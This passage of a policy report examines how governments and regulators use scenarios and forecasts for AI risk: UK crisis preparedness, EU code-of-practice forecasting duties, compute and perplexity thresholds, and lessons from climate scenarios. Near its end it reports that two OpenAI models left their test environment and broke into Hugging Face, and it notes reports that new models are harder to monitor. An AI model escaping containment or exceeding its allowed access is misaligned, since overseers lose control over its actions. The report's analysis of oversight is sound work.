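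If the agreement holds in a larger study, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept. But some of the agreement follows from the definitions. Anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm test also passes the no-regret test, and anything that passes the worst-case test is load-bearing. Overlapping rules tend to give similar rankings, though the decisive-only result shows that they don't always. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps rather than calculating regret in the sense used above, so it leaves out what the same money could have done elsewhere.

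Governments could improvise more for some threat classes than for others. The share of needs that required advance preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could do some of the work. These percentages are first guesses about things most states have never tried.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If 12 indispensable measures each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 28% (0.9¹²). Funding half of such a set may achieve very little, which is a problem for finance ministries that usually fund programmes piece by piece. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The researchers suggest that either the list is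 missing a capability or emergency response is the wrong tool for the problem.

Mengesha and colleagues also compared their library with GO-Science's five futures for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of the futures, which they take as a sign that the resulting priorities hold under the government's own uncertainty. This claim is too strong, because by the same rough coding only 14% of the library fits Slow Burn, and the scenarios as a whole are closer to Take-Off. A government that prepared for the library and then got Slow Burn would have bought a lot of equipment for emergencies that mostly could not happen. As the invented table showed, leaving out the slow future can determine the result. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library determines the weighting.

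For now, the pilot's practical advice is to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and to check in advance whether officials have working contacts at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Such networks tend to form during a crisis, as in the financial crash of 2007–08 and Covid-19. These steps cost little, so the case for them depends little on the ratings. The case for expensive measures, such as the means to cut off computing power, depends on the ratings much more. A full study would have to rate 1,820 pairs of scenario and capability (65 × 28), with several experts rating each pair.

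### The British risk assessment and the wrong pandemic

The National Security Risk Assessment, Britain's main assessment of national dangers, does rank risks by likelihood. It is classified, but the National Risk Register is its public version. For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once officials have excluded the highly unlikely ones. The department then estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

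Under an older guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, a risk qualified only if it could credibly occur within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these limits exclude the novel dangers of advanced AI.

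The probability floor of 1 in 100,000 may not be the main obstacle, since some forecasts put the probability of an AI catastrophe far above it. But officials could also exclude a risk because they lacked the evidence to assess it. Such evidence is usually lacking under deep uncertainty, so a danger can stay off the list because experts disagree about its size.

The two-year limit is partly out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 register, sets a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps both periods. A longer period covers more AI risks but makes their likelihood harder to estimate. At November's rate, METR's time horizon would grow about 100,000-fold in five years, and hardly anyone would confidently estimate the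 probability of what AI systems with that horizon might do.

The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, rather than an acute one that calls for an emergency response. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so the register does include AI as something that speeds up cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) says that the technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss of control. Jarvis does not say there who would respond to a loss of control, or with what powers.

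British pandemic planning shows that a government can rank a risk first and still prepare for only one version of it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic ranked first on the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people spread before they feel ill. In a Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot recalled advice that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By then about 211,000 people had died. A better ranking would not have helped much, because a pandemic already ranked first.

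The old guide encouraged this by asking for one generic scenario wherever several would have similar consequences. Two diseases may kill the same number of people and still need different responses. If people are infectious only once they have symptoms, isolating the sick may be enough, but if they are infectious earlier, the government also needs to test people who feel well. AI scenarios could differ in the same way. A plan for a cyberattack by criminals may rely on arresting them or cutting off their money, and neither would stop a model that nobody controls.

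Another speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), who had served on the Lords committee that examined the system, complained that it was biased against unlikely but very damaging events. The government has since changed part of the system. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the worst-case scenario had been based on influenza and reports that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. A review of the method is considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. The UK Government (2025) had also begun a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios.

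Officials already test 23 national response capabilities against the worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 a separate team challenged their conclusions for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues propose adding AI scenarios to this exercise, which seems sensible because it needs no new institution. But they found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

### When to act, and who decides that the time has come

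The pilot covers what a government should be able to do, but deliberately leaves out when it should pay for it. Cheap measures can start at once, but officials need a condition, agreed in advance, for when to start costly ones.

Several AI companies already use a form of this called an if-then commitment. The "if" is a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the "then" is a safeguard the company must have in place once a model shows that capability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. But a company's commitment binds only that company, and Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals do. A state would need its own planned response, including a named official with the legal power to act.

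Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, advise matching the trigger to the policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in employment and wages, provided the government has already built the payment system, which takes years. Support for research and technical training should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is wasteful.

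They also set out the case against preparing mainly for fast progress. Almost any precaution looks justified when compared with a possible catastrophe, while the harm from a bad rule, such as small firms never getting started, is hard to see. In response, they propose beginning with expertise, testing and monitoring, which are useful however fast AI progresses, and stating openly which other policies assume a particular timeline.

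Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" because people may still dispute whether a trigger has been met. AI has passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise a continuing assessment, without promising a particular response. This is in slight tension with their advice to set concrete triggers, unless a trigger starts a review and leaves the decision open.

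Suppose a government defines RAND's trigger of AI completing several-week software projects as a 50% time horizon of 80 hours, and METR then reports 90 hours with an interval from 45 to 200. A company can reply that the true figure may be below 80. A critic like Naam can add that test tasks are not real projects, and someone else may object that a system that fails half the time does not count as completing them. Each objection has some merit, and the dispute could easily continue after the next two models are released. Legislators can choose something easier to measure, as the European Union has done with the computing power used in training, but computing power is only an indirect measure of danger.

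A government can reduce the damage from such disputes by requiring less evidence to start a review than to impose a costly rule. Suppose two tests each detect a real crossing 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, with independent errors.

| Trigger | Real crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either test is positive | 96% | 19% |
| Both tests are positive | 64% | 1% |

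The first version suits a review, where a false alarm wastes a few weeks of officials' time, and the second suits an order to suspend a product. Real tests of AI often share tasks and methods, so their errors will overlap and using two will help less.

The agreement should also settle beforehand who does the measuring, how to treat a wide interval and what happens while the parties disagree. If nothing happens until everyone agrees, anyone who benefits from delay has a reason to keep disagreeing. This incentive matters most for RAND's other trigger, on automated AI research, which only the companies' own records can confirm. A government could require the review to begin on a fixed date unless the company has opened those records to an independent assessor.

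## Scenarios and forecasts in the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

A regulator can also ask AI companies to write scenarios and forecasts themselves. The European Union does this through a code of practice for general-purpose AI, models that can do many kinds of tasks. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write scenarios of how their most capable models could cause serious harm, and to estimate when those models will become more dangerous. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

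### A binding law and a voluntary code

The code is based on the AI Act of 2024. Article 55 requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not mention scenarios or forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) added both when it turned these four duties into detailed commitments.

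No company has to sign the code. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which gives companies a reason to sign. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, counted 29 signatories in February, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that don't sign can comply with the Act in their own way, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A signatory that refused to estimate any dates would break the code, but the Commission would have to show that it had also broken the Act before fining it.

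The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information (Article 91), test a model (Article 92), and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model (Article 93). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101), as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

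### What signatories have to write

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the commitments. These are the ones that deal with the future:

| Measure | What a signatory does | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1(2)(c) | Estimates when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and gives its assumptions and uncertainties | Required wherever the company uses tiers |
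| 2.2 | Writes scenarios for each systemic risk | Required, but the company decides how many and how detailed |
| 3.1(6) | Forecasts general trends in algorithms, computing power, data and energy | One of eight example methods |
| 7.2(2) | Lists foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would fail | Required |
| 7.3(4) | Describes how it will develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI | Required |
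| 7.5 | Reports changes that affect the risks, such as a much more efficient design | Required, but the kinds of change are only examples |

A scenario in this code is a path from a model to a disaster, which is closer to Kahn's meaning than to Wack's. Companies must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Measure 2.2 does not require them to describe contrasting futures for AI progress like those the OECD and GO-Science described. The disputed trend affects the estimates of dates.

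A hypothetical cyberattack shows how scenarios and forecasts fit together. A criminal gets past a model's safeguards, the model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, and the attack spreads before anyone repairs the flaw. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 30% and 50%, each given the steps before, an attempt succeeds 3% of the time. If the company's next model raises the chance of finding a flaw from 30% to 80%, an attempt succeeds 8% of the time. A regulator who knows the scenario still needs to know when the next model will arrive to judge how urgent the danger is.

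Under Measure 4.1, a company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), it estimates when it will pass the highest tier reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The estimate can have consequences, because Measure 4.2 requires the company to act before going further if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" become unacceptable, though the code does not define "soon".

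Companies write all of this themselves, and they have an interest in choosing scenarios that their existing safeguards can handle. The AI Office has one way to widen the set, Measure 2.1, which requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the Office or its panel of independent scientists and to use it in their risk modelling. The Office could therefore publish its own breakthrough scenario and ask each company what the scenario would mean for its models.

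### Two companies, two dates

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have similar models, each with a 50% chance of carrying out a cyberattack that would take an expert 40 hours. Both companies define the next risk tier as attacks that would take an expert a working month, or 167 hours. To reach that tier, the length of the attacks the models can carry out must double about 2.06 times (log₂(167/40)).

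Alder uses METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and expects to reach the tier in 404 days. Birch uses the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months and expects to reach it in seven and a half months. If both file on 1 December 2026, Alder will forecast January 2028 and Birch will forecast July 2027.

The six-month gap affects the annual review under Measure 1.3, in which a company checks whether its safety framework suits the models it expects to develop over the next 12 months. Birch has to include the more dangerous model in that review, while Alder can leave it for next year. A slow forecast postpones expense, so Alder may have a commercial reason to choose the older trend, though that choice is also defensible.

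The AI Office would receive both frameworks without redactions, within five business days of their approval. It could then ask:

| Question | Where the code supports it |
|---|---|
| Why does your trend start in 2019, and what date do you get if it starts in 2023? | 1.1(2)(c): assumptions and uncertainties |
| When did you expect to reach your current tier, and when did you reach it? | 4.1: the safety margin considers how accurate past assessments were |
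| Will AI do more of your research in the next six months, and does your date allow for that? | 7.3(4): development plans |
| Could your safeguards for the next tier be ready by July? | 1.1(2)(b) and 4.2: safeguards for each tier, and action before a foreseeable risk |

The Office should not show Alder its competitor's filing, but it can ask both companies about METR's public figures. If Alder does not answer, the Office can send a formal request under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A forecast that simply turns out wrong would be much harder to punish, because signatories have to estimate only what they "reasonably foresee" and the code allows for changes in information about future plans. The Office would have a stronger case if Alder had told its own engineers to expect the tier in July.

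Testing the models under Article 92 would show whether either company had already reached the tier, but not when a company that hadn't would reach it. If the Office had to act before knowing which company was right, it should not average the two dates, because neither company forecasts the resulting date of October 2027, and it would be too late if Birch is right. The Office could ask both companies to prepare safeguards for July and put off the most expensive measures until a test showed that the tier was close.

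Answering the same questions would also give each company a track record. Suppose Alder puts the chance of reaching the tier by 31 July at 15% and Birch puts it at 55%. A standard scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If a model reaches the tier, Alder scores 0.72 and Birch 0.20; if none does, they score 0.02 and 0.30. One result proves little, but the results of dozens of questions over several years would show whose forecasts deserved more weight.

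At present, companies can define their tiers differently, so their dates may differ even when they expect the same progress. The code also lets them use estimates produced with other providers. A joint estimate might be more accurate, but if every company filed the same one, the AI Office would no longer see their disagreements.

### A threshold that rests on a trend

Companies have these duties only if their models pose systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In July 2025 this threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

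The threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate its computing power before training starts, but it works only while computing power is a good guide to ability. Two trends are weakening that link. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* puts growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold falls further below the frontier and covers a growing number of ordinary models. The safety chapter's chairs wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

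The second trend works in the opposite direction. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so later models need less computing power to match today's best. If a leading model takes C operations to train, the threshold is T and efficiency grows by a factor of e each year, an equally capable model can slip below the threshold after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(e)

years. The table assumes a leading model that takes 5 × 10²⁷ operations, close to the 2026 figure in the Centre's fastest scenario, and includes two higher thresholds that the Commission might consider.

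| Threshold | Years until an equally capable model falls below it | After a breakthrough makes training 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 5.7 | Still covered, for another 1.5 years |
| 10²⁶ | 3.6 | Not covered |
| 10²⁷ | 1.5 | Not covered |

The low threshold creates paperwork for companies with unremarkable models, but it provides a margin of safety if a breakthrough makes training more efficient. Raising it would spare those companies the paperwork but remove the margin. An advance that cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 1,000 would bring the example model down to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, below all three thresholds.

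Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. That is fast compared with the Act itself, which took more than three years to pass. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Companies with models above the threshold can argue that those models should not be classified as systemic risks.

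These powers help only if the Commission hears about the breakthrough. Measure 7.5 covers this kind of news, but the only companies that report under it are signatories whose models the rules already cover. Suppose a start-up of 20 people discovers the more efficient method and uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model as good as the best. The Act still requires the start-up to notify the Commission if its model has such high capabilities, but the start-up has to judge that itself, and concluding that it does would bring a lot of extra work. If it publishes the method, dozens of others could train similar models before any delegated act took effect.

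The chairs suggest that the Commission explore thresholds based on capability as well as computing power. In the start-up's case, a shared test would work much better than a lower compute threshold, because a threshold low enough to catch every model that might use the new method would also cover many harmless ones.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would rely on a different measure. They want AI companies to agree on how capable their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

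Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, after the first stage of training and before later stages such as reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

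That is a small numerical change for a very large gain in ability, so companies would have to agree on a limit to the second decimal place. Testing on easier code could easily produce a difference of 0.02, which is almost a tenth of the whole improvement.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. Kaplan also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gap comes from training after the first stage. A limit on the first stage alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

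Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that perplexity is easy to game. For example, a company might leave most code out of the first stage and add it later. Its model would score badly when measured but still program well when released.

The two measures have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| | Training compute | Perplexity | The code's risk tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
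| A breakthrough makes training cheap | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it if the tests cover the new abilities |
| A company adds reinforcement learning | Counts it | Misses it | Detect it if the tests cover the new abilities |
| Comparing companies | Fairly easy | Impossible while each uses its own code | Difficult while each defines its own tiers |

Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 is a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit, even though it relies on an index that outsiders cannot check. If an independent body held a shared set of test code, scores would be easier to compare but would still not reflect the later training. Perplexity would be more useful as an early warning. Under Measure 1.1, companies already choose points during development at which they run extra tests. A fall in loss could be one of these points, and a misleading score would then lead to only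 a few days of unnecessary testing.

The two proposals, which are not legally binding, also differ on who would do the checking. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post suggests evaluators who work inside the companies.

### What the AI Office has done with the filings

Little is publicly known about how the AI Office uses the scenarios and forecasts it receives. The Commission does not appear to have published how many it has received, what dates the companies gave, or any decision that relied on them. No other AI regulator seems to have published similar information.

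The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

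Most of the questions that have become public are about past events. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which is closer to the warnings Measure 7.5 is meant to produce. When the Office met signatories in July, they discussed monitoring after release and clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor has. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions no discussion of forecasts.

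One of the incidents could have tested the scenarios. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Loss of control is one of the four dangers that signatories must cover, so OpenAI should already have had a scenario for it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that scenario resembled the break-in. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

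Confidentiality partly explains the silence. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100. In 2025 they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier AI and work out what it meant, and they called for a foresight unit.

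There has been some progress since then. In November 2026 the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory forum, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The published summary does not indicate whether the review used the companies' forecasts. Another problem, raised in an open letter that Uuk describes, is that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

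The Office could publish some of what it knows without exposing any company. If ten companies each give a date for each of the four dangers they must cover, the Office could publish the earliest, median and latest date for each danger every year. This could help European governments. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, find that Europe has limited awareness of progress at the frontier. They quote Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that it now expected this in 2026.

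## Climate scenarios: regulators and a disputed baseline

Climate policy has the longest record of officials using scenarios while experts disputed the baseline. For years, researchers treated one very-high-emissions pathway as the expected future, although its developers had meant it as a high-end case. Central banks later used climate scenarios to test lenders, and the study behind their newest damage estimates was retracted in 2025.

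### How an upper case became "business as usual"

Climate models need so much computing power that researchers can run only a few emissions pathways through them. For the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, energy researchers supplied four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each pathway's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed 12 billion people by 2100, slow technological progress and a vast expansion of coal.

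The developers chose RCP8.5 because it was extreme. About 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy led to less forcing than RCP8.5, as Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. But it was also the only one of the four RCPs with no climate policy. Until the more detailed Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) appeared in 2017, about five years late, anyone who wanted to show a world without climate policy had little else to use.

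The developers' wording also contributed. Keywan Riahi and colleagues had described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of the range. Hundreds of later papers used "business as usual" without the qualification. Riahi told Hausfather that the paragraph should have been clearer.

The label matters because a policy's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that climate damage would cost $300 billion a year in RCP8.5, $200 billion in a middling future without climate policy, and $100 billion with a strong policy. A study that uses RCP8.5 as its baseline would put the policy's benefit at $200 billion a year. If the middling future is the realistic one, the actual benefit is half that. Researchers who helped design the RCPs had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways, because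 the four made different assumptions about population, technology and the economy.

### The objection and the replies

In January 2020, *Nature* published *Emissions*, a comment in which Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. By then, solar and wind power had become much cheaper, and coal use was slightly below its 2014 level, whereas the worst-case pathway required it to multiply.

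Estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood still varied widely. Hausfather had cited a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance assuming no climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is large enough to change a cost-benefit calculation.

Some replies concerned how people would use the argument. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientist Michael Mann noted that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but called the change "not very substantive".

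Schwalm and colleagues (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway. Total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and they found it the best match for current and stated policies up to mid-century. The match with past emissions is weak evidence about emissions in 2100. Emissions that grow by 2% a year for 15 years and then level off would match a pathway of constant 2% growth for those 15 years, but 80 years later they would be only about a fifth as high as the pathway. The comparison with stated policies is more relevant, but only for decisions about the period up to around 2050.

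A better reason to keep an upper case is that warming depends on how the climate responds as well as on emissions. Thawing permafrost, for example, could release more greenhouse gas. When researchers ran climate models on RCP8.5's emissions and used the models to calculate the resulting carbon dioxide, forcing averaged 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. A city deciding how high to build a flood barrier needs to consider such outcomes even if they are unlikely, while a finance ministry estimating what a carbon tax would achieve needs a scenario nearer the middle of the range. The pathway therefore still had uses, as critics of Hausfather and Peters argued, although Hausfather and Peters were right that it should not be labelled "business as usual".

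### A new set without a no-policy future

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, describe the scenarios that climate modellers will run for the next IPCC report. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. None of the seven new scenarios assumes a world that never had climate policy. The table gives four of them, with figures from Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

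| Scenario | Assumption | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming by 2100, with 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old set) | Fossil-fuelled growth without climate policy | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 stay in place | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
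| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues try to prevent another mislabelling by stating that High is not business as usual and that nobody should treat Medium as the most likely future. Medium includes policies that governments are carrying out, but not pledges. The team gives no probabilities, because researchers disagree on the judgements needed to calculate them. But it does expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle, since it designed High to be "as high as plausible". This gives readers a rough ranking, and many will probably still use Medium as a forecast.

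The plausibility of High also depends on excluding damage from climate change. The economic models behind the scenarios leave this damage out so that other researchers can add it later without counting it twice. High therefore describes a world that warms by more than three degrees without any harm to its economy from the warming.

Climate policy is only part of the reason the highest scenario is now lower. Hausfather estimates that real progress explains about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C difference in warming between SSP5-8.5 and the path of current policies. The rest exists because the old baseline was never particularly likely.

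The revision quickly became political. The American president posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* by Hausfather, Peters and Forster. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* charged that the pathway had misinformed costly regulations. RealClimate (2026) replied that scientists had planned the new set of scenarios for years, as they had every earlier set. That answers the president's claim, since the developers had not offered RCP8.5 as a forecast, but it leaves the complaint about regulations unanswered. An official who relied on a paper calling RCP8.5 business as usual may well have overestimated what a rule would achieve.

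### From a storyline to a bank's losses

Central banks use climate scenarios to test whether lenders could withstand climate damage or a sudden change in climate policy. Most base their scenarios on those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors founded in 2017. The NGFS uses one set of models to project energy use, emissions and carbon prices in each scenario, and another to convert the results into variables that banks use, such as national output and interest rates. It also uses a damage function, a formula that estimates how much output is lost as the climate changes.

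Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists supervisors that have used successive versions of the scenarios. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of Canada used the second version, Singapore's regulator used the third, and the authorities in Hong Kong and Japan used the fourth.

The ECB's 2022 exercise shows how regulators can turn a storyline into estimated losses. In one of its short-term scenarios, the price of carbon emissions rises abruptly and the economy has three years to adjust. In another, drought and heat cut output for a year, and in a third, floods damage property. The ECB turned these stories into figures for growth in each industry and for property prices, and 41 large banks estimated the effect on their loans and investments.

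The calculation for a single loan might look like this, with invented figures. A steelmaker emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a price rise of €100 a tonne costs it €100 million and reduces its annual profit from €150 million to €50 million. Its bank, which has lent it €500 million, raises the chance of default that year from 2% to 6%. If the bank loses 40% of the loan in a default, the expected loss is

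loan × chance of default × share lost

or €500 million × 0.02 × 0.4 = €4 million before the price rise and €12 million after it. The bank repeats this for its other borrowers and adds up the results.

The 41 banks projected losses of about €70 billion across the three short-term scenarios, or €1.7 billion per bank on average. The ECB warned that this considerably understated the risk, because the projections covered only about a third of the banks' exposures and the scenarios did not include a general economic downturn. About 60% of the banks in the wider exercise had no framework for testing climate risk.

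The ECB treated the exercise as a way to learn. It used the findings as qualitative evidence in its regular review of each bank and pressed banks to improve their data and models. This was a sensible use of loss estimates it did not trust, because weak record-keeping is a problem in any scenario. The ECB did not convert the losses directly into higher capital requirements, which set how much of their own money banks must hold against losses. In September 2026 an updated guide for supervisors proposed new tools, and *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports that these could include extra capital. If supervisors required extra capital, an error in a scenario would cost banks and their borrowers money.

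### The retracted damage study

In November 2024 the NGFS published its fifth set of long-term scenarios (Phase V), using a new damage function from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published in *Nature* that April. Earlier functions relied mainly on average temperature. The new one also includes temperature swings, yearly rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme downpours, and it allows for a climate shock slowing growth for several years. The NGFS (2024) said the estimated losses had "significantly increased", and Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* puts them at about 15% of world output by 2050, roughly three times the earlier estimates.

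Two critiques in *Nature* then identified separate problems. The economic data for Uzbekistan were inaccurate, and removing that country changed the results substantially. The study had also underestimated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as independent. A hundred districts that suffer the same drought do not provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence about how droughts affect an economy.

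The researchers accepted most of this and corrected both the data and the method, according to Retraction Watch. In their revised analysis, the estimated loss of income by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025, as their institute reported in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They planned to submit a new version.

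In August, the NGFS had told users in a notice on its website that the revision had "limited impacts on results". That was fair for the central estimate but not for the range, which matters more to a bank preparing for bad outcomes. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to be aware of it when applying Phase V. It promised a new method in the next set of scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and advice from a new independent scientific committee. That set was not among the latest publications on the NGFS website in late October 2026.

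The network also said that results that included physical damage from the study were no longer reliable. The retraction did not affect results covering only the move to a low-carbon economy, the short-term scenarios, or any earlier set of scenarios. None of the six supervisory exercises that Forvis Mazars lists used Phase V, so they were not affected either. A bank that had used Phase V for its own damage estimates had to repeat the work with another damage function or explain why it still trusted the old result.

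In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Pielke argues that users should ignore the Phase V results. This goes too far, because many of those results never depended on the retracted study. But Pielke has a point about the physical estimates, since a bank told to "be aware" of a retraction still does not know which number to use.

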